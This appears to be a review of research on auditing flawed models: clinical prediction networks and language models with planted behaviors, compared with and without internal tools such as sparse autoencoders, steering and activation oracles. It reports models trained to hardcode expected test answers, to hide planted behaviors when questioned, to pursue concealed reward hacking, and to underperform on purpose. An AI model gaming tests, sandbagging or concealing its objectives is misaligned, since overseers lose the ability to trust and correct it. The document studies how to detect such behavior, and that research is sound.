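The auditor's precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 40% by the preset check, or 85% if the first two kinds of failure count as right. In a different field, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that when people checked a sample of an AI auditor's reports of major benchmark faults, they confirmed 73% strictly and 91% at least partly.

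Someone approving a model mainly needs to know whether the list of problems would look different for a sound model. The length of the list did not help, since the auditor listed an average of 17.3 problems per run on clean models and 10.0 on flawed ones. The number depended mostly on the kind of model. The auditor listed about 20 problems per run for boosted trees and boosting machines, whose predictions jump at many cut points, and 1.5 for logistic regression. An approver who refused every model with a reported problem would have refused the model after 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, a false alarm rate of 88%.

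The order of the list is much more useful. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. On the clean models, the first problem passed the check in only 6 of 24 runs. So an approver who flagged a model only when the first listed problem passed would have had a sensitivity of at least 94% (68 of 72 runs) and a false alarm rate of 25%. These figures are probably optimistic, because they come from the same runs that suggested the rule. But some of the six alarms may be real faults that the clean models learned from the trial. Liu and Yang similarly suggest that a program should check every reported problem on the model before a person reads it.

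The auditor also listed relationships that a doctor wouldn't expect, and the researchers tested these on patients who joined the trial later. Of 601 such relationships from the clean models, 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. An ordinary statistical scan of the training data produced a shorter list, and 28% of its relationships held. After the researchers filtered both lists on the training data, the rates were about equal (33% and 30%). An accurate description of a model includes the noise it has learned, so a surprising finding about the model is weak evidence about patients.

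### Radiotherapy networks read from their weights

The weights did not help to find a flaw in either preprint. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tried the reverse arrangement, giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights but no tools. Their small networks, most with 433 weights, decide whether a treatment plan for head and neck cancer can go to automatic planning or needs a physicist. The right answer follows from four written rules, such as sending the case to a physicist if the requested dose exceeds the permitted maximum.

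These flaws included real shortcuts that the networks learned in training. In one version, every training case that broke the jaw rule also broke the maximum dose rule, so the networks learned to ignore the jaw rule and missed every case that broke only that rule. Other networks learned an outdated spinal cord limit, 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose) away from the current one. The last kind had a hidden trigger that made them wrongly send some cases to automatic planning when the tumor region measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimeters.

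| Planted flaw | Found from the weights | Found with up to 150 queries | Found by a simple statistic on the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rule hidden behind another | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Shifted spinal cord limit | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simple statistic for hidden rules measured how large the first layer's weights were for each rule's inputs. If a network ignores a rule, the weights on that rule's inputs tend to stay small. Language models also seem to read mostly first-layer weights. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, and GPT-6 Astra could usually tell from the weights where objects appeared on the board but mostly missed how the game worked.

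Sound networks were harder to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared two of five without being forced to answer. It cleared a third only after the researchers told it that its time was up, and called that verdict tentative. It wrongly judged the fourth to be flawed and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Safety filters in the software interrupted most of these audits, so the result may understate what Claude can do. Nusrat and Nusrat still consider this the most important result for approval, since an auditor that can't recognize a sound model can't clear one for use.

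With at most 150 queries, no calculator and no access to the weights, Claude Opus 5.5 found every hidden rule and shifted limit it was given in two to three minutes, faster than by reading weights. It was worse at saying exactly where a network failed. When the researchers checked its claims with new cases, 5 of 11 held up fully, compared with 32 of 38 from weight reading by all the language models they tried. Liu and Yang describe the query-only condition in this study as worse than reading the weights and attribute this to the small budget for queries and calculation, but the results only show that it was worse at locating failures.

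The query budget plausibly explains that difference. An auditor that reads the weights can calculate exactly where a unit switches on, while 150 queries spread over eight inputs locate a boundary only roughly. The trigger covers 4 of the 320 cubic centimeters in the permitted range. If 30 of the 150 queries were of the kind the trigger affects, with volumes chosen at random, the chance that at least one fell inside it would be 1 − (1 − 4/320)³⁰, or 31%. With the calculator, an auditor could try every volume in small steps, if it thought to.

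When the rules are written down, a program can check the network against them. One such program ran all 21 networks in the main experiment on about 400,000 cases each in 0.4 seconds. Every flawed network made at least 354 errors, and no sound network made more than three. But as Nusrat and Nusrat point out, a few lines of code could then replace the network, which isn't true of the models an approver usually sees.

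### What the scripts had to know

In all three studies, a script matched or nearly matched the language model, but the researchers always wrote it knowing which flaws to look for. Liu and Yang's script for the stroke models used a list of ten established risk factors and searched for the three kinds of flaw they had planted. An early version found no subgroup in a trial run, and they rewrote it before the real audit. None of the final script's 45 reports failed the check, but this was almost guaranteed because the script and the check used the same measures. In the study of unrecorded deaths, one of the researchers' two scripts missed the group.

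The stroke prompt also helped GPT-6 Astra by asking for the three kinds of problem that the researchers had planted: a misjudged subgroup, a reversed effect and an abrupt step. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what the auditor would find if it weren't told what kinds of flaw to look for. A language model should have an advantage there, since a script can search only for what its author thought of. Until someone tests this, a script is the better choice for a known kind of flaw, because it is faster and gives the same answer every time.

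### Few inputs and common flaws

The largest network in these studies had 38,401 weights, while image classifiers have millions. For an auditor who only queries a model, the number of inputs probably matters more than the number of weights. A program can test all 300 pairs of the stroke models' 25 inputs, but the 150,528 values in a small color photograph form more than 11 billion pairs. So the finding that access to the weights adds nothing may well hold for larger models of hospital records, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for image classifiers. Liu and Yang also suspect that the small number of inputs and the smoothness of their networks made the task easier.

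Only this one research group has compared a calculator with and without the weights. They kept their plans in a private repository, not a public registry, and designed some of the conditions after seeing earlier results. Outside evidence supports the idea that calculation is the bottleneck. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of small networks. At first its accuracy stuck at 45%, because it had learned to take a cue from the question instead of using the weights. It reached 99% after the researchers broke the calculation into steps. That model had special training, though, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a specialized model's success is not evidence that a general model can do the same.

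In the stroke models, 23 of the 24 flaws also changed the predictions for at least 6% of patients, so almost any large set of queries would include affected cases. Only the radiotherapy trigger was rare enough that ordinary queries could easily miss it. Claude Opus 5.5 found it in one of three networks by reading the weights and in another by sending queries.

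## Auditing language models with and without internal tools

If internal access helps auditors anywhere, it should help with language models, which accept any text, whereas the stroke models take only 25 inputs. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by building language models with known flaws and having auditors look for them with and without internal tools. Many of these flaws are unwanted behaviors, such as flattering the user, rather than shortcuts. But the auditor's job is much like that of someone approving a diagnostic model, because both have to find a fault that nobody has described to them.

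### The tools

Gradient attribution scores the words or fields of a prompt much as it scores the pixels of an image. Relevance patching is a variant that uses different rules for passing credit back through the network.

The logit lens shows which next tokens score highest partway through a language model's computation. The model processes a prompt in layers, and its last step turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to the activations of an earlier layer.

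A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a few features. Before an audit, another language model usually writes a short label for each feature, and the auditor reads the labels of the strongest ones.

A steering vector is a direction in the space of a model's activations. A common way to get one is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest statements, and subtract the second set's average activations from the first's. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes pushes its answers toward honesty, and the auditor compares these answers with the model's normal ones.

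An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the audited model's activations. The auditor can select part of a conversation and ask, for example, what the audited model is planning at that point. Like any language model, the oracle can give a fluent answer that is wrong.

The alternative is a prompting tool, which needs only query access. It puts the model into situations that an ordinary chat would not create, where the model may reveal more. Some prompting tools use a helper model that writes many different prompts, sends them and returns the answers together.

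### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of these tools in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One copy gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Another gets much more upbeat as a conversation goes on, and a third writes the answers that the tests expect into its code when a programming problem is impossible.

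The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that show it. They then trained the models not to admit the behavior when asked, using either a milder or a stricter method. With 14 behaviors, that makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model under audit and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and a run succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

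| What the auditor had besides chat | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three prompting tools, with a helper model | 51.6–58.0% |
| One of the same prompting tools, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The prompting tools were no better than plain chat until the helper model took over writing the prompts. Most of the gain therefore came from the number and variety of the prompts.

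The five internal tools (the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering) helped with only some models. On models trained on documents with the milder method, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on conversations with the milder method, the rate was about 34% with or without them. On models given the stricter training, the auditor did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with an internal tool than with chat alone.

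These gains and losses roughly cancel across all 56 models. Steering toward honesty lowers the average, and the other four internal tools succeed about 38% or 39% of the time, slightly above plain chat and far below the best prompting tools.

The success of the prompting tools also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The best one succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The tool probes a model with text that looks more like a document than a chat, so it probably works better on models that learned their behavior from documents. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and got the stricter training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four groups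 is most like a model whose flaw wasn't planted.

The scoring allows the auditor ten guesses, so even a successful audit may leave an approver with nine wrong suspicions to check. All 56 models carry a planted behavior, so the benchmark measures sensitivity but not the false alarm rate. Claude Opus 5.5 had trouble clearing sound radiotherapy networks, which suggests that this rate could be high.

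### One behavior that a sparse autoencoder helped to find

One of the planted behaviors is skepticism toward AI regulation, which appears only when the user brings up specific laws. On the version trained on documents with the milder method, the auditor found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's strongest features had labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the auditor asked the model about AI policy until the bias appeared.

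The tool worked as an internal tool should, by suggesting a topic that the auditor hadn't thought of, and ordinary questions then confirmed the suspicion. But the autoencoder reached only 8 of 16, while the activation oracle reached 14, and two of the prompting tools with a helper, which had no access to activations, reached 15. The autoencoder's score may also somewhat overstate its performance, because the model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools.

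None of the internal tools helped with the model that praises only Anthropic's researchers. A prompting tool succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool led the model to write text like its training conversations, in which users mentioned working at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up on that. This model was not among the 12.

A tool that performs poorly on average can still be useful. With Petri's reports, the auditor found a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 with plain chat. Plain chat worked better on a model that withholds information to protect animals, where the auditor found the behavior in 60 of 64 runs, compared with 37 of 64 with Petri's reports. An approver with enough budget could run both audits and combine the lists of suspected behaviors, though this would produce more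 wrong suspicions.

### Why good evidence often failed to help

Before running the full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful information about the hidden behavior. Some tools that did well on this check still didn't improve the audit. The researchers read through the runs and found three main reasons.

The auditor often hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the prompting tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 never called it. With the helper, that tool reliably exposed certain behaviors in the models trained on documents, but without the helper, the auditor found them in only about 15% of runs. When the auditor did use a prompting tool, it tended to choose prompts close to what the model would have written anyway, which revealed little.

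A tool could also lead the auditor away from things it would have found alone. After reading Petri's reports, the auditor questioned the model about a third as often as it did with plain chat. In half of the runs, it used those questions to ask about ideas from the reports, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which almost never came up otherwise. Steering models toward honesty was worse, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued the confessions. On the models trained on documents with the milder method, the auditor did 5 points worse with Petri and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

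In other runs, the auditor saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. On the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder returned a close clue, a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried a problem with no solution. On the model that gets peppier, Petri's query-based reports directly described the rising enthusiasm, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

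Some of this may improve with a stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model by current standards, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow. But they had already built several filtering stages for the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle, because the tools' raw output was too long and noisy for the auditor to use. An approver who buys an internal tool would need someone to do this work too.

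### Hidden decision rules

In AuditBench, the quality of an auditor's questions affects the results so much that it is hard to isolate what the internal tools contributed. Zhong and colleagues, whose bound on the value of an internal tool came up earlier, avoided that problem by using a fixed set of questions. They trained 720 copies of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to follow a hidden rule. Each model reads a description with ten fields, such as a car's brand, color and horsepower, and answers yes or no. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields.

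A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each answer, a third learned to give a false reason based on fields the rule ignores, and the rest were not trained to explain their answers.

The auditor always received ten random descriptions with the model's answers. It also got either nothing more, the model's own explanations, or the output of one internal tool on the same ten descriptions. One language model, GPT-5.1, wrote down what it took the rule to be, and another, GPT-4.1, used that rule to predict the answers to 90 other descriptions. These are the shares of correct predictions, averaged over 240 models per column:

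| Extra information | Models with no explanation training | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
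| None, but a script that knows the rule is a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

If the model explains itself truthfully, asking it works best. If it gives no useful explanation or a false one, the two gradient methods gain about 3 to 5 points, and the other internal tools give no measurable gain. The 90% intervals are about ±2 points, so the gains are small but probably real.

The last row further weakens the case for internal access. The script uses neither internal access nor a language model, and takes a majority vote among the decision trees that fit the ten answers. It scored within about a point of gradient attribution in every column and trailed relevance patching by only 0.2 to 3.1 points. Knowing what form the flaw takes helped about as much as reading the gradients, but an approver rarely has that knowledge.

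The gradient methods helped the auditor identify which fields mattered much more than they helped it predict answers. The researchers scored the fields named in the auditor's rule with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. Relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4% for the models with no explanation training. For rules that use four fields, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A four-field rule can contain 15 yes-or-no tests, each with its own cutoff, and ten examples are too few to work those out.

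The F1 result may be more relevant to someone looking for shortcuts in a model. An auditor who learns that a credit model uses the applicant's first name has found the problem, even without knowing the exact rule.

### Why gradients helped and the other tools didn't

Every tool in this comparison gives each field a score, and the scores vary across fields and models. For 80 of the car models, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in a tool's scores came from which field it was, from the value in the field, and from whether the hidden rule used the field, which is the only one of the three that helps the auditor.

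| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, weighted by gradients | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens scores depended mostly on the field itself. If "brand" scores high in every model, including those that ignore it, the score can't help anyone find the rule. Relevance patching gave a field a high score mainly when the model's decision depended on it. Both gradient methods separated used fields from unused ones with an AUC above 0.79, while the sparse autoencoder performed at chance.

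The concept probes had the same problem with skin images, because tools that only read activations mostly show what was in the input. A gradient measures how the output responds to changes, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know.

The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It ran 78 experiments and discarded more than 45 ideas. The result was 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching alone, which is within the margin of error. The agent found no new source of information inside the models.

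These results come from small models and rules about ten labeled fields. The auditor also couldn't choose its questions. That favors the internal tools, since relevance patching added about 10 points when the auditor had only three examples and added less as it got more examples.

### Predicting ordinary behavior

Planted flaws are convenient because the researchers know the right answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a way to establish the right answer for behavior that nobody planted. Their software runs a model on thousands of real users' prompts, 30 times each, and another language model picks out answers that look strange. An investigator model then makes various edits to the prompt and counts how often the strange behavior still occurs.

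For example, Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, explained code containing a function that adds a random whole number to an offset. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 tries, the model gave the range for the inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 tries. The model had evidently taken a shortcut by relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

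The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. The false claims are not obviously false, because the investigator had thought each edit worth trying. After filtering out edits that changed several things at once or gave unstable results, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma 3, 682 true and 612 false.

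A predictor model was then given the conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could not run the edit, but in some runs it could use an internal tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-text description of the activations at any chosen word. The table gives the AUCs of the estimates, with true claims as the positive cases.

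| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any of the three predictors, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried to make the tools work by allowing between two and ten consultations per claim, varying how many words the predictor could examine at once, and having another model optimize the instructions overnight. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor, the AUC never moved by more than 0.012 across these settings, and every interval included zero. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

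The tools did change the predictors' answers. With Claude Opus 4.8, each tool reversed between 8% and 16% of the yes-or-no answers, usually to "this edit would make no difference". The natural-language autoencoder lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the two effects roughly canceled out.

Tool outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behavior, but hardly ever the link between them. Only three of 479 true claims had a description that stated the cause outright. Softer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

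In one case, the autoencoder made a prediction worse. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma 3 looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default setting for an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma 3 had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect, so it lowered a correct estimate of 0.56 to a wrong 0.32.

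In another case, the descriptions helped. Gemma 3 had recommended a model that can't generate text as the best choice for building a chatbot. The predictor had to estimate how likely it was that reminding Gemma that chatbots must reply in natural language would fix this. The autoencoder detected no distinction between models that can generate text and models that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

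This is strong evidence against three popular tools but weak evidence against internal access in general, because the study tested only tools that read activations. It left out gradient attribution, the one kind of tool that helped in Pando. It also deliberately excluded steering, because changing a model's activations comes close to running the edit itself.

Anyone with query access could also make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and present their test as a stand-in for questions that can't be answered by making an edit, such as whether a model realized it was being tested and didn't mention it. An approver who suspects a particular shortcut can usually check for it by making the edit, and should do so.

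### Who needs help thinking of a suspicion

Supporters often say that the real use of these tools is to suggest causes, which the auditor can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had pointed researchers to the cause of a strange behavior. They described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of tries.

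In AuditBench, by contrast, working out what to suspect was a large part of the difficulty, because the auditor didn't know which behavior to look for. In the four published cases, somebody had already seen the model do something odd and wanted to know why, and a capable language model can list the likely reasons. An approver checking whether a model uses a shortcut is closer to the AuditBench auditor's situation, because such a model gives mostly right answers on ordinary test data, and nothing looks odd.

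### Evidence in favor of internal tools

The best-known success is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues described in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score should measure, and to conceal that objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams of human auditors found it without knowing beforehand what they were looking for. Karvonen and colleagues include this game among the settings where activation tools clearly helped. (They include AuditBench too, which is generous given the results above.)

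The game shows that people can find a concealed objective. It is weaker evidence of how much internal access helped, because with only four teams, it is hard to separate the auditors' skill from the value of their tools. The same people also can't repeat the game, because they now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game with human teams, in which the flawed models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Query access was not enough to identify those models.

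Another cited method uses two versions of a model, from before and after its last round of training. An AI agent compares their activations on the same text and tries to work out what the training was about. It did this significantly better than agents that could only send prompts. A developer has both versions and could easily run this comparison, but an outside approver would need access to two sets of weights.

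### Turning gender up and down inside a model

Auditors usually test for bias in decisions about people with counterfactual pairs, such as loan applications that differ only in whether they say "male" or "female". Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) argue in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* that such edits miss much of what a model associates with gender, and they make the change inside the model instead.

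They calculate a steering vector for gender from sentences full of gender stereotypes. For each loan application, they remove any mention of gender from the text and run the model up to the layer where the vector applies. There they subtract whatever gender signal remains in the activations, add the vector multiplied by a number λ, and let the model finish. They repeat this for values of λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, and fit a straight line to the model's predictions. The slope is their measure of bias. If the predicted chance of bad credit is 30% at λ = −1, 25% at 0 and 20% at 1, the slope is −5 points.

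The table gives the results for 1,000 loan applicants and four models, in percentage points. A negative number means the model is less likely to predict bad credit for women.

| Model | Gender stated in the text | Clearly male or female first names | Steering | Steering with a vector from other data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
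| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

The standard test would have shown almost no bias in Llama 3.1, while steering found a good deal. For Fin-Llama3, a version of Llama for financial work, the standard test's result even had the opposite sign. To check whether the steering result reflected the model's ordinary behavior, the researchers put first names into the applications without stating the applicant's gender, and compared names that nearly always belong to women with names that nearly always belong to men. The results were much closer to those from steering.

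So the usual input-output test had missed the bias. But the test with names, which needs only query access, also found it in Llama 3.1 and Fin-Llama3, so the usual test failed because of the edit it used. Steering gave a reason to look for a better edit, since an auditor who had seen the third column would have known that the first might be misleading.

The sizes of the effects are only loosely comparable. The slope covers one unit of λ, which is half the distance from the masculine to the feminine end, while the other tests report the whole difference between two groups. Doubling the steering vector's length would also double the slope. The researchers set that length using a separate set of texts, which they acknowledge may not represent the inputs of a real audit.

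Steering did have one clear advantage over adding a name to an application, in that it had less effect on how the model weighed everything else. Cyberey and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in the predictions each of the other inputs explained, such as credit history or length of employment. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

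### When the methods disagree about direction

The second task is harder to interpret. The models had to decide whether to convict a defendant based only on something the defendant had said, either in African American Language or in the English that most white Americans speak. Cyberey and colleagues measured the effect of race by changing the dialect, by stating the speaker's race, and by steering the models.

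When the text stated the speaker's race, all four models convicted Black speakers less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points. Steering the models toward "Black" made all four convict more often. Changing the dialect shifted conviction rates by at most 3 points in either direction. For Saul 7B, a model built for legal text, the difference in conviction rate was −14.7 points with stated race, +2.9 with dialect, and +19.7 with steering. Using a steering vector calculated from other data, it was +4.6.

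Cyberey and colleagues regard steering as the more reliable method because its two vectors always agreed on the direction, while the two kinds of text edit often didn't. That agreement is a good sign, but the vectors could share a mistake, and their values for Saul 7B differ by a factor of four. Each method may also be correctly measuring something different. A model could react one way to an explicit statement about race, which developers handle carefully, and another way to subtler signs of it.

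The researchers used real names to confirm the credit scoring result, but they have no such confirmation for the convictions. In practice, a model would read the defendant's words, and changing the dialect of those words had little effect in this test. An approver would have good reason to investigate Saul 7B further, but not yet to reject it for a 20-point bias.

On two other tasks, college admissions and medical questions, steering and the ordinary tests both found little bias in most models. This suggests that false alarms are uncommon, though nobody knows for certain that these models were unbiased.

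### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The evidence from AuditBench, Pando and the auditing games depends on flaws that researchers put in deliberately. If such flaws are easier or harder to find with internal tools than natural ones, the comparisons could overstate or understate how much those tools help.

There is good reason to think that auditing games are easier than audits of ordinary behavior, because training a finished model on one narrow behavior changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps a secret word. An auditor can find the word by reading which concepts are active just before the model answers and picking the one that appears nowhere in the conversation. When a model misreads a function because of its parameter names, there is no such stray concept. The names are already in the prompt, and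 the auditor has to work out that they caused the error. This could explain why the same tools that helped in auditing games did not help with ordinary behavior.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 80 of the Pando models that Zhong and colleagues had released and found that the training had damaged them. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted flaw.) The models scored about 86% as high as the original Gemma 2 on a standard test of conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's.

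Wang and colleagues then retrained the same 80 models with the same hidden rules, using a gentler method that teaches a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. This repaired most of the damage. When they ran the internal tools again, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered the most general ability, and recovery explained about a quarter of the differences in that improvement. The finding that the logit lens adds nothing therefore rests partly on damaged models. The correlation doesn't show how much the tool would improve on healthy models, though, so it doesn't establish that the tool works on them.

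The same researchers found a similar pattern in 19 models that another group had released. The closer a model was to its original in general ability, the more often the logit lens showed words related to the planted behavior.

### Three demographic biases in a medical model

Wang and colleagues also planted biases closer to the shortcuts a medical model might learn. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. These biases are in the weights, unlike the flaws in the stroke models, so internal tools could in principle detect them.

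An auditing model, Gemma 4 31B, saw ten biased answers from each of 163 versions and could then ask its own questions, with or without internal tools. The tools were steering toward honesty, a sparse autoencoder, and the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. They helped most clearly with the bias about race, which was the easiest to identify. All three improved the results there. The bias about age was the hardest to identify, and steering made the results for it worse.

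The auditor's success with questions alone depended strongly on whether the model mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement). An approver with query access can check whether a model mentions these traits, but a reliable internal tool would be most valuable for models that use a trait without mentioning it.

The internal tools did not look consistently better or worse on more realistic models. Among versions with the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in those that kept more of their medical knowledge. Among versions with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations across many versions that also differ in other ways, so they don't show the effect of realism alone.

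Wang and colleagues recommend a simple way to make a planted flaw less artificial, which is to average the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights.

In one version with the age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it dropped below the researchers' threshold only at q = 0.6 or less. Meanwhile, the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style moved back toward the original's. Models like this are a fairer test for auditors than most of those in the studies above, but they still contain one flaw that somebody deliberately trained in. A hospital's model may instead have picked up a shortcut gradually, along with everything else it learned from its data.

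## What approval and release decisions rest on

Regulators who approve medical AI rely almost entirely on behavioral tests and on what a model's maker writes about it. Some developers of large language models rely more than regulators do on inspecting a model's internals, and they inspect their own models before release.

### What the FDA recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. It has authorized about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device doesn't have to use AI.

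In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers should submit, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalizing it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming year. The FDA had previously kept it on a lower-priority list of documents to publish as resources permit. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, so makers can use another approach that satisfies the law.

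The FDA recommends that test data generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and says at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Makers may need a higher share of US data than for traditional devices, because AI models can be more sensitive to quirks in their data. The FDA also recommends that makers fix their analysis plan in advance, keep the test data away from the developers, and account for any difference between the version they tested and the one they release. These steps match the first part of the external validation procedure described earlier.

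Testing a model at three sites will usually catch a common problem but often miss a less common one. If the model relies on a shortcut that fails at half of all hospitals, three hospitals picked at random will miss the problem only 12.5% of the time. If the shortcut fails at 10% of hospitals, they will miss it 73% of the time (0.9³), and the maker would need 29 hospitals to have a 95% chance of including at least one where it fails. Picking sites that differ in scanners and patients improves these odds, but only if the maker has some idea of which differences matter.

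The FDA also recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. Results by site would have exposed the problem with Zech and colleagues' pooled pneumonia detector, which did much better on the two hospitals' images together than on either hospital's images alone.

The draft calls for enough patients to establish a subgroup's performance statistically only if the maker claims a particular performance for that subgroup. Otherwise, it calls for "reasonable numbers". With 40 patients and a measured accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval extends about 12 points on either side, so a subgroup result can look acceptable even if the true accuracy is below 70%.

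The FDA warns, without using the word "shortcut", that models can learn features that are peculiar to a study's data and irrelevant to the disease, especially when patients from different groups come from different sites. For example, a model may use a demographic trait because one group was sicker in the training data. The FDA adds that this can be hard to spot in a complex model, and concludes that the evaluation depends on the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data.

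For robustness, it recommends testing reasonably foreseeable changes in the input and the conditions of use, in proportion to the risk. Its examples for images include rotation, changes in light and random noise, which matter for a skin analyzer that runs on any smartphone. A classifier that relies on surgical ink could still pass all of these tests, because a slightly rotated or darker picture still shows the ink and the link between the ink and the diagnosis remains.

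### What a written description of a model can show

Makers should also describe each model's architecture, inputs, features, parameters and training in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one. This description covers the model's internals but isn't an internal audit, because nobody has to search for a flaw. A model built from it would not be a reliable substitute for the original, given how much D'Amour and colleagues' retrained models differed on stress tests.

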